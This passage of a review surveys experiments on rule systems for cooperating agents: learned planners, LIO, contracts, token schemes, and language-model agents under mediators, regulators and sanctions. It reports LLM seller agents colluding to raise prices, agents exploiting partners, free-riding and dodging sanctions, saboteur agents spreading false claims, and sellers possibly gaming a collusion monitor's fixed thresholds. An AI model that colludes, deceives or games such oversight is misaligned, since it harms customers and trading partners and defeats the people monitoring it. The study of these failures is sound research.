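When Baumann and colleagues allowed the planner only to redistribute points, mutual cooperation fell from 98.7% to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 99.1% to 69.2% in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken it hardly changed, at 98.9%. They suggest the best way to fix the Stag Hunt is to make mutual defection less attractive and mutual cooperation more attractive. Transferring points between two agents that made the same choice can't do this for both.

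Still, redistribution can solve the Stag Hunt in principle. If a lone defector has to transfer more than 1 point to the lone cooperator, cooperating is always the better move. The standard deviation of 45.3 points suggests that the planner found a workable transfer in most runs and missed it in the others. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce this average and spread.

Limiting the planner's information did more damage. In the runs described so far, the planner had the exact formula linking the agents' policies to their average rewards. When it had to estimate that link from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it stayed at 96.0% in the Stag Hunt. The planner also intervened far more, and its average payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points per round.

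In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) later tried the same planner in a harder setting, the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid of nine squares and pick up red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero points.

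Over 250,000 episodes, the planner raised total reward above zero, but by very different amounts in the five training runs. It never produced full cooperation. In some runs one agent received much more reward than the other, and in one run an agent's reward was far below zero, before counting the planner's rewards and penalties. Baumann suspects that the planner was rewarding or punishing agents for picking up coins of any colour, which led one agent to collect more of them.

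This planner's objective was the sum of both agents' rewards, yet one agent ended up with a lower task reward than it would have had if both agents had been greedy. An unequal result is therefore weak evidence of a biased objective, since a planner with an unbiased objective can produce the same pattern by performing poorly. To distinguish bias from poor performance, an auditor could repeat the training and check whether the same agent loses each time.

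### Agents that learn to pay one another

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the planner's job to the agents. In its method, LIO, each agent has an ordinary policy for choosing moves and a separate incentive function that sets how much reward to send each of the other agents, based on what they did. Training alternates between updating the policies and updating the incentive functions.

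1. The agents play an episode and send one another rewards.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more in total, counting both its task reward and what the others sent.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own task reward in the new episode, minus a cost for the rewards it gave in the first one.

Baumann's planner also rewards agents according to how the rewards will change what they learn. The main difference is that the planner tries to increase welfare, while each LIO agent acts as a small planner trying to increase its own task reward.

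The separate incentive function matters because the benefit of a gift arrives late. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. An agent that rewards its partner for pulling the lever doesn't benefit until the partner has learned from the reward, which usually takes many episodes. When ordinary learners had giving as just another action, they solved the game in some runs and failed in others. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. The result that nobody gives gifts in a one-shot game doesn't apply to them, because they learn over many episodes.

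The Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments has the same payoffs as the earlier contract example: each agent loses 1 point if both cooperate, and a lone cooperator loses 3 while the defector loses nothing. Two LIO agents reached a joint reward near −2, the best possible. Yang and colleagues also prove that two idealised LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

They then paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner that couldn't send rewards. The joint reward was near −3. The LIO agent rewarded the other agent for cooperating but defected itself.

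An example shows why this suits the LIO agent. Suppose it pays 1.1 points for each act of cooperation. An ordinary learner facing a defector then gets −3 + 1.1 = −1.9 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it cooperates. The LIO agent loses only the 1.1 points it pays. If it cooperated too, it would still have to pay its partner not to defect, and would end up with −2.1. Any payment only slightly above 1 point leads to the same choice.

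The biased planner in the earlier theoretical example produced the same outcome by giving player 2 a bonus to cooperate while player 1 defected. Here there is no central planner, but one agent gains a planner's power over the other because it can shape the other's learning and the other can't do the same. The ordinary learner is no worse off than under mutual defection, but nearly all of the gain goes to its partner. And since a gift involves no commitment, the LIO agent could cut its gifts and benefit until the other agent learned to stop cooperating.

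Yang and colleagues warn that they don't know how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. They also point out that recipients can't reject the rewards. A more capable agent might accept some and refuse others, depending on how the giver behaves. Contracts give agents this kind of choice through the veto.

LIO agents also need a lot of information. In the basic version, each giver knows the others' internal parameters. A decentralised version estimates them from past moves. It solved both versions of Escape Room that Yang and colleagues tried, though it learned more slowly. It still needs each agent's observations and individual rewards. Agents with different owners might not want to share this information.

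An agent that pays others for good behaviour has to judge that behaviour, and its judgement can get worse during training. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. LIO agents divided the work: one cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. At several points in training, the apple picker paid much more for successful cleaning than for attempts that missed, but after 40,000 episodes it was paying for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed. The error did little harm with that partner, but a new one could have collected payments without cleaning anything.

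### Contracts against gifts and central control

Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents to use contracts in five games, each with two, four and eight agents. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup, the games included a public goods game and Harvest, in which apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many. In the fifth game, Emergency Merge, cars approach a junction with an ambulance stuck behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, while a car loses only 1.

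They compared contracts with gifting, separate training and joint training. In separate training, each agent maximised only its own reward. In joint training, a single controller chose every agent's moves to maximise welfare.

Standard learning methods handled contracts well in the simple games but did poorly in larger versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Early in training, an agent can't tell whether a contract is good because the agents haven't yet learned how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two phases. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents play under random contracts and learn how to respond to each. After that, their play stays fixed while the proposer learns which contract to offer and the others learn whether to accept.

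With this method, contracts produced higher welfare than gifting in all five games. They also beat separate training in every setting except two-agent Harvest, where the field is so large that the agents rarely interfere with each other. In most of the complex games, contracts matched or beat joint training. Among the simple games, the main exception was the public goods game with more agents, where joint training's single controller did better than the two-phase method.

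A controller with power over every agent could lose to agents bargaining for themselves because of the number of combinations it has to consider. If each agent has five possible moves, two agents have 25 joint moves and eight agents have 390,625. With limited training, the controller often didn't find the best combination. This is evidence that direct control becomes hard to learn as a group grows. It doesn't show that contracts beat a planner, because none of the alternatives had a central party that set incentives and left the moves to the agents.

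The agents also had less freedom than the word "contract" suggests. Engineers wrote the contracts by hand, which required knowing in advance which behaviour caused the problem and how to measure it. The proposer chose only a single number. In Cleanup, for example, this was the payment for each piece of waste removed, between 0 and 0.2 points. In Harvest, it was the fine for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby.

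In the public goods game, each agent invests between 0 and 1, and the group shares 1.2 times the total equally. With four agents, an agent that invests 1 gets back 0.3 from its own investment and loses 0.7. The contract charges agents for whatever they don't invest, so a charge above 0.7 per unit makes full investment worthwhile. The engineers allowed charges of up to 1.2. If they had set the limit at 0.5, no proposer could have made full investment worthwhile. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that, to work in more realistic settings, their approach needs ways to find suitable contracts automatically.

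Training also weakened the veto. While the proposer was learning what to offer, acceptance depended on at most two randomly chosen agents, which made it easier for the proposer to explore. In a group of eight, at least five agents therefore couldn't block a trial contract. The results are better evidence that the contracts raise welfare than that every agent would have agreed to them. The welfare figures also don't show how the agents divided the gain, and the theory predicts that the proposer would take all of it if the contracts were flexible enough.

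### What peers still have to agree on

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) avoid a central coordinator in *D3C* because they see it as a single point of failure that would have difficulty keeping up with a large population whose incentives keep changing. Instead, each agent decides how to divide its losses among the group's members. If agent 2 assigns 30% of its losses to agent 1, agent 1 has a reason to help reduce them. Agents try small changes to the division and reverse direction if their losses rise.

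No coordinator calculates the division, but the agents still have to follow common rules. Each agent's shares must add up to 100%, so that nobody can make losses disappear. Agent 1 also has to accept the 30% that agent 2 assigned to it. If agent 1's owner could secretly remove that part from its objective, agent 1 would pass on its own losses and ignore everyone else's.

Agents that reward each other with tokens need to agree on what a token is worth. In a scheme called MATE, an agent that is doing well sends its neighbours a token, which counts as reward, and they reply with a positive or negative token depending on how well they are doing. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tested token values from 0 to 8 in the Coin Game. A value of 1 worked well under the usual rules but failed when they scaled down the game's rewards. Values that were too large also failed, and the range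 that worked narrowed as they added agents.

The tokens also had to be equal. Two agents cooperated most when both used a value of 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other 2. Agents with large tokens strongly influenced agents with small ones, which Altmann and colleagues call a manipulative form of cooperation. Their influence resembles the LIO agent's power over the learner that couldn't give rewards.

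Their solution, MEDIATE, has each agent estimate a suitable value from its own expected rewards. The agents then calculate the average without revealing their estimates, using a simpler version of the secret sharing described earlier. Suppose three agents have estimates of 1, 2 and 3. The second agent splits its 2 into 0.7, 2.1 and −0.8, keeps one piece and sends the others to its neighbours. The other two agents do the same. Each agent adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums total 6, so every agent knows that the average is 2 but not what each of the others submitted.

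In the two-agent Coin Game with smaller rewards, agents using one version of MEDIATE took coins of their own colour 97% of the time, compared with 69% with a fixed token of 1 and 50% without tokens. With six agents, the best version reached 50% and the fixed token 39%, though the best version's results varied widely between runs. When the six agents estimated values but didn't agree on a common one, they reached 18%, compared with 16% without tokens, so most of the benefit came from the agreement. In Harvest, MEDIATE made almost no difference to welfare.

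An average is easy to manipulate. If five agents submit 1 and the sixth submits 13, the agreed value is 3. The secret sharing that protects the agents' privacy also hides which agent submitted 13. Altmann and colleagues say tests with adversarial agents would be useful.

Some of the same researchers later removed the token altogether. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences between their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 points and its partner gets 0. The defector reports its 4 points, the partner replies with the difference, and the 4 points move from the defector to the partner. An agent now does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It gets 3 points instead of 0 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of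 1 against a defector.

DRIVE's payments adjust automatically when the rewards change. If every reward becomes ten times larger, a MATE token has to be worth at least 10 points where 1 point used to be enough, while the differences that set DRIVE's payments also become ten times larger. Altmann and colleagues tested this in four games by raising, shrinking or cycling the rewards during training. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. Agents with a fixed token cooperated much less in almost every test, and sometimes less than agents without any incentive scheme.

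DRIVE needs a common unit of reward, though it doesn't need a token value. The proof assumes that any change affects all agents' rewards in the same way. If two agents cooperate and get 3 points each, but one records its reward as 30, that agent will look far better off than its partner and the exchange will penalise it for cooperating. Agents that measure success in money, time or customer ratings would first have to agree on a conversion rate, and whoever set that rate would decide how much each agent's interests count.

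The method also relies on agents to report truthfully. In a larger group, the penalty an agent receives depends on the neighbour that appears most exploited, so a single false reply can cause an honest agent to be penalised. Altmann and colleagues call this a fragility of their method. But the same rule also lets a single honest neighbour penalise a defector.

A defector can also avoid the exchange by never reporting its reward, because the exchange begins only when an agent that is doing well reports. In a game between two agents, the silent defector keeps its 4 points. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no lasting advantage, and its partner would indeed learn to defect in response, but that returns both agents to the original dilemma. To prevent this, someone with the power to control admission or inspect the agents would have to make sure that every agent runs the protocol.

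### A planner against two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two markets in a much larger simulation, an artificial economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The results seem at first to favour central control by a wide margin. The planner estimates demand from noisy data, calculates how much each sector must produce and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The second market, called the meta-market, has smoother price changes and larger reserves.

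The score is a weighted average of eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution, so lower is better. In five test economies held back from the main comparison, the planner's average loss was 0.110, compared with 0.270 for the meta-market and 0.313 for the ordinary market. The planner had the lowest loss in every economy and under every set of weights. A search found no conditions under which the planner's loss exceeded the meta-market's, although it came within 5% under one set of weights when supplies were short.

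Fernández Salguero then examined why the planner won so consistently. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all, close to the 59 or so that chance alone would leave empty. Firms couldn't move into an empty sector, however high its prices rose, so those sectors relied on informal supply and on reserves worth 10% or 22% of demand. The planner set a production target for every sector and didn't have to pay to build capacity in the empty ones.

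The comparison favoured the planner in other ways too. The planner used a table of how much each industry needs from the others, while firms neither saw this table nor had to buy the inputs in it. The planner also had a rule, with no equivalent in the markets, to try to meet at least 94% of essential demand where capacity allowed, and essential demand was one of the main things the score measured. In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78%. This shows that a rule for protecting essential goods works better than having none, but a market with emergency reserves or rationing might have done well too.

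The planner kept these advantages when Fernández Salguero generated another 100 economies with the same program, and it beat both markets in all of them. Every economy had the same gaps in supply, so the consistent result is weak evidence about planners in general.

Despite the title, the benchmark doesn't test polycentric planning either. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used "polycentric" for systems with several partly independent centres of authority whose responsibilities overlap. The simulated planner is a single algorithm. Regions give it information but have no budgets, make no decisions and can't appeal its targets. Fernández Salguero points this out and suggests adding regional and sectoral planners that negotiate with one another.

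### What a benevolent planner leaves untested

In both planner simulations, the researchers set the planner's objective, and the planner had nothing to gain from abusing its position. Baumann's planner was designed to maximise welfare and had no use for the fines it collected. Such simulations can show whether a planner is able to produce cooperation, but not whether a planner with interests of its own would choose to.

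The benchmark goes further by setting the planner's violations of rights to zero before any economy runs, so even the search for the planner's weaknesses could never find a violation. That search includes institutional capture among its ten types of attack, but capture doesn't affect the formulas for the planner's output, so a captured planner supplies essential goods as before.

The LIO agent that faced an ordinary learner is better evidence about how a self-interested planner would behave. It used much the same look-ahead method as Baumann's planner, but for its own benefit, and it learned to exploit its partner without being told to. Researchers could test a self-interested planner directly by running Baumann's program with the biased planner from the earlier example, or by letting the planner keep the fines.

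The agents in these simulations were also too simple to manipulate a planner. Baumann's planner pays for cooperation while it is rare and stops once it is common. An agent that understood this could withhold cooperation to keep the bonuses coming. The simulated agents only adjusted one number towards whatever had just paid better, so they could not have discovered such a plan.

The switch-off test covers only the mildest way of losing a planner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without a planner fall back to 1 point each. An intruder who kept the planner running could fine each agent the maximum 3 points every round, whatever it did. The agents would gain nothing by cooperating and would end up with −2 points each, and they could not escape the fines because they have no way to leave.

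## Experiments that give language-model agents different rule systems

The agents in these simulations learned from their rewards but couldn't read the rules behind them. A language model can read rules, object to them and draft new ones. Researchers can therefore put the same model under several rule systems and compare the results.

### Voting on a contract or a mediator

In the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule system by having six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. The models, from four developers, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

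In the public goods game, three agents decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both charge 2. In the Trust Game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which quadruples the money and decides whether to share it.

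Under repetition, agents keep the same partners and see the last three rounds. Under reputation, the partners change, but agents see what each new partner did recently. A fuller version of the reputation system also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved. The contract and mediator systems begin with a vote.

1. Each agent drafts a contract or a plan for the mediator.
2. Each agent approves as many drafts as it likes. The draft with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
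3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.
4. The agents play the game.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these systems can support full cooperation in equilibrium if future rounds are likely enough, so theory didn't predict which would work best. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

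| Rule system | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the calculated results of users gradually switching to whichever models earned more. Contracts started ahead of mediators because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a good mediator. Once those models became rare, the gap disappeared.

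Repetition did almost as well in the end, without anyone to enforce an agreement. This is the best evidence in CoopEval that a central authority isn't needed, but it applies only to agents that keep meeting the same partners. When partners changed, cooperation was much lower, and giving the models more information about past behaviour didn't help.

The vote worked well partly because the group needed only one good draft. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the Trust Game, the share was only 50 to 67% for every model except Claude. A model that drafts well could therefore have a lot of influence over the rules, even though every agent has an equal vote.

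The gains were also divided unequally, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation without transfers, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although this figure varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice, a problem that mostly disappeared once the models that occasionally defected became rarer. In theory, a veto keeps an agent from ending up below its outside option, but only if the agent correctly predicts how the others will play.

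### A market with saboteurs

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested eight rule systems in a longer-running market. Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, had instructions to care only about their own point totals. Each agent could produce one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit, and gained 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed.

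An agent that produces two units and swaps them for one unit of each good it needs earns 6 − 2 = 4 points. But the agent that receives an offer can defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. A fifth of all stock spoils each round, so agents have to keep trading.

Each run lasted 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added 4 saboteurs at round 51, 4 more at round 101 and 8 more at round 151, which made 16 saboteurs among 34 agents. The saboteurs followed a fixed program that offered trades and never delivered. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned, where "honest" means not a saboteur.

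| Rule system | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completes trades that agents delegate to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores, cut links and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warns, fines and suspends agents under fixed rules | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents exchange messages and remember past trades | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
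| Contracts | Two agents sign, and a breach costs 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a running trust score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 point to file a case against a defector | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | An agent pays 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market didn't collapse when agents could only communicate. Agents traded with the same 7 to 9 neighbours and remembered each partner's record, so they already had the benefits of repeated trading, and the other rule systems added to these.

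Most of the ranking was also in place before the first saboteur arrived. The only later changes were that contracts and public reputation swapped places, and the regulator, at first level with communication alone, moved above it. The totals therefore mostly reflect how well ordinary selfish agents used each system, and only partly how well the system resisted attack.

The mediator was free and easy to use. At the start, the agents proposed and voted on its rules, choosing whether it should complete a trade on the offered terms, split the difference or cancel. If both sides of a trade delegated and the rule was to complete it, neither could cheat. Agents delegated 57.8% of their trades, and no agent defected in the rest. The agents were also told that delegation was their strongest tool against defection, which probably increased its use.

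### Why contracts did badly

Contracts did worse than no formal rules in this experiment, although they ranked first in CoopEval. Agents made 2,717 trades under contracts and 12,563 under communication alone. They drew up 4,817 contracts, but rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, one party breached 708 (21.3%).

Ng and Shen argue that selfish agents saw the penalty as a risk, since they could trade without signing anything. Each contract also took several steps, which gave agents more chances to refuse. Agents that would have delivered anyway gained little by signing. In CoopEval, by contrast, the agents had no trading partners to protect and no reason to cooperate without a contract.

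The flat 6-point penalty may have been too small for large trades. An agent that fails to deliver three units can trade them again for goods worth up to 9 points to it, so it can profit from the breach. The penalty should have deterred a breach over a single unit, but the saboteurs never delivered, regardless of the penalty.

The trade count overstates the harm from contracts, which cut the number of trades by 78% but lowered the average honest agent's total by only 7%. The trades that went ahead must have been larger or more reliable. In the last 50 rounds, contracts did slightly better than communication alone. The compensation could help explain this, since the victim of a one-unit breach received 6 points instead of a good worth 3.

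### Why the regulator produced the most equal outcome

The regulator penalised agents for cheating too often and for doing too little, which meant producing less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row or completing fewer than two trades in five rounds. Penalties rose from a warning to fines of 2, 4 and 6 points and then a three-round suspension. Ng and Shen attribute the equal outcome to the regulator enforcing uniform behaviour.

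The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if every agent has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has almost everything. It was 0.068 under the regulator and 0.221 under the mediator. On average, two randomly chosen agents therefore differed by about 14% of the mean amount under the regulator and 44% under the mediator.

The difference could be large enough to change which system is better for the poorer agents. If each market had a richer half and a poorer half, with no inequality within either, the reported totals and Gini coefficients would put the poorer half at about 1,113 points under the regulator and 868 under the mediator. Whoever sets the objective would then have to choose between helping the poorer agents and raising the average.

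All these results come from one run per rule system. Ng and Shen later tested the mediator against six other kinds of saboteur, again with one run each, and the totals ranged from 1,350 to 1,773. That 423-point spread is wider than the mediator's 347-point lead over communication alone. The different attacks must account for some of the spread, but without repeated runs nobody can tell how much is chance. The large gap between the mediator and peer sanctions is more convincing than the order of the systems in the middle.

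### A public rule book for colluding sellers

Ng and Shen based their regulator on a design in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). That paper deals with the opposite problem, sellers that cooperate too well. Two language-model agents act as sellers and each decide how much of two products to make. A product's price falls as its total output rises. The sellers can collude by taking one product each.

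The experiment builds on an earlier one in which a product's price is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is total output. Each seller can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If they compete, each earns about 1,444 per round and customers pay about 63 for either product. If each makes only its cheaper product and sets output to maximise its profit, each earns 1,800 and customers pay 70. A planner that maximised the sellers' welfare would therefore encourage this division, even though it harms customers.

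Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues try to stop this collusion with a governance graph. The graph lists the states a seller can be in, mainly active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A public file that can't change during a run contains the graph, the penalties and the conditions for returning to good standing.

1. A program called the Oracle checks public market data for signs of collusion, such as each seller specialising in one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
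2. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case.
3. A second program, the Controller, moves the seller to another state, but only if the file allows that move.
4. The Controller applies the penalty and records the evidence and the decision in a log that nobody can edit.
5. Each seller gets a notice with its status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of better behaviour earn a credit that can reduce the penalty. The researchers explain deterrence with the condition

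*pS* ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction and *S* is the expected loss if it does. In the example, collusion gains each seller 356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so if this were the only sanction, it would have to follow collusion at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, 20% would be enough.

The experiment ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another. The researchers compared the graph with two alternatives, no rules and a written ban on collusion in each seller's instructions, and ran each condition 90 times. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

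| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. These results are much stronger evidence than a single run per condition would provide.

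The threat of a fine alone was not enough. The 90 runs had 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 runs ended without any enforcement action. By contrast, the planner trained by Baumann and colleagues rarely had to pay or fine its agents once they had learned to cooperate.

It's also hard to tell how much the fines contributed. The sellers under the graph received regular notices advising them to make both products, while the written ban came with no penalties or feedback. A test with the notices but no fines would help separate the two effects.

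The researchers also measured collusion by specialisation and market concentration, both of which the Oracle monitored. Sellers could score better by making both products while keeping output low and prices high. Profits fell partly because of fines, so the profit figures don't show how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might learn to game fixed thresholds.

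The public file limits the Controller's power because a seller with access to it and the market data can check whether a fine followed the rules, much as a bidder can check the price in a credible auction. The log also helps outsiders find mistakes. But the researchers chose the thresholds and penalties after trial runs, and the sellers had no vote and couldn't leave the market. Publishing the rules makes them harder to break secretly, but it doesn't make them fair or let the sellers change them.

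### What happens when agents punish one another

Peer sanctions avoid a central judge by letting every agent decide whom to punish. Each sanction takes 1 point from its sender and 3 from its target. In the marketplace, peer sanctions had the lowest score, 685 points. Ng and Shen say that agents left it to others to give up points to punish, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the score should have been close to the 1,209 points under communication alone. The lower score suggests that agents did punish one another, or traded less because they feared punishment.

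In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without before contributing to a common pot. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The pot grows by 60% before the group shares it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend 1 token to give another agent 1 token or take away 3. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

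The table shows some of the results after 15 rounds. o1 and o3-mini are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
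| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Most of the reasoning models contributed less than the other models, and some often free-rode. They also tended to avoid the group with sanctions. A sanctioning system therefore needs some control over who can leave, because otherwise the agents that most need sanctions can escape them.

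Even agents that accept sanctions can waste most of what they gain from cooperation. o3-mini agents with high reasoning contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. They earned 37, so sanctions destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round. The agents would have been better off if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o used no punishment and had the highest earnings of any model.

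All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often. A reward here costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1 token, so it is a gift. It can encourage an agent to contribute, but it doesn't penalize an agent that is indifferent to gifts.

These experiments are from early 2025, and o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini had only one run each. The agents were not told to maximise their own tokens. In CoopEval, which did give agents that instruction, newer models defected without a rule system whether or not they reasoned first. The difference between reasoning and other models may therefore not apply to newer models.

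Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated a well-known human experiment with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Four agents play a similar game for ten rounds, with and without the chance to punish. Among humans, punishment raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Agents of all six model sizes contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less with punishment than without.

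One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, but contributions didn't rise with that model either. Calling the punishment a fee or a deduction made no consistent difference.

Teo's paper is a working draft on one older family of models, and who got punished changed with model size and wording. The program that read the agents' answers counted unreadable ones as no punishment, so the real amount of punishment may have been higher. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that agents will enforce rules well just because people can. Spreading the power to punish removes the central judge but makes the system depend on every agent's judgement.

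### The simulator that never cheats

In all these experiments, the researchers and their software kept important powers even when the agents appeared to govern themselves.

| Power | What agents decided in some experiments | What researchers or their software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | How to pursue the goal they had | What the agents' goal was, if they had one, and what counted as success |
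| Proposing rules | The contract terms or the mediator's plan | The available options, the regulator's rules and the price of a sanction |
| Judging facts | Whom to trust or punish | Who had delivered, defected or broken a contract |
| Executing payments | Whether to sign, delegate or pay for a sanction | Every transfer, fine and mediated trade |
| Admitting or excluding | Which neighbours to cut off, or which group to join | Who entered the market, and when the regulator suspended an agent |

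In the marketplace, the agents chose the mediator's rule, but the simulator always carried it out exactly as written, along with the regulator's fines and the contract penalties. The simulator could also take 6 points from any saboteur that broke a contract, while a real enforcer might find that the saboteur had no money or had disappeared. The study compares different rules under the same perfect enforcer, so it can't show whether a trustworthy mediator is better than an untrustworthy one, or whether contracts protect agents from a corrupt centre.

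This matters most for the mediator, whose success gave it the most to control, with about 4,800 trades passing through it. A corrupt mediator could give one agent's goods to another without taking anything in return. The recipient could then trade the unit it had kept for one worth 3 points, so it would have a reason to give up almost 3 points for the favour.

Like the planner in the earlier examples, the operator could also charge a flat fee without cheating on any trade. Honest agents earned about 1.7 points more per round with the mediator than with communication alone, so a fee just below that would take nearly all the benefit if trading stayed the same.

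An outage might be less serious, since agents that could only communicate earned 78% as much as agents with the mediator. The loss would probably be greater with many saboteurs, since the figure was only 70% in the last 50 rounds. Agents that had come to rely on the mediator might also take time to adjust, but this wasn't tested because the mediator was never switched off partway through a run.

Ng and Shen tested the mediator against cleverer, language-model saboteurs. The most damaging version reduced the average honest agent's total by 13.3%, to 1,350. Its saboteurs made tempting offers that they wouldn't honour. They also sent messages that mentioned a real trade, which an honest agent could check, but added a false claim about a partner's motives, which it couldn't. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

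These saboteurs attacked the agents' trust in one another. They were also instructed to vote for mediator rules that protected honest agents less, but they could not influence the rules because the only vote took place before they entered the market. If the agents had voted again after round 150, the 16 saboteurs would have been close to a majority.

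## Experiments that put language-model agents in charge of the rules

Other studies give one language-model agent power over the agents it plays with, or let the agents write the rules themselves.

### A manager who also plays

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Hierarchical Game. Five agents each get 20 tokens a round and privately decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the agents share it equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so it does best in a single round by contributing nothing. Each agent ends the round with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

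One of the five agents is also the manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. It can then spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on rewards gives the target 3. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, so the manager can cancel the gain by spending 5. If the agent then contributes fully, the manager gets 6.4 tokens back in the next round.

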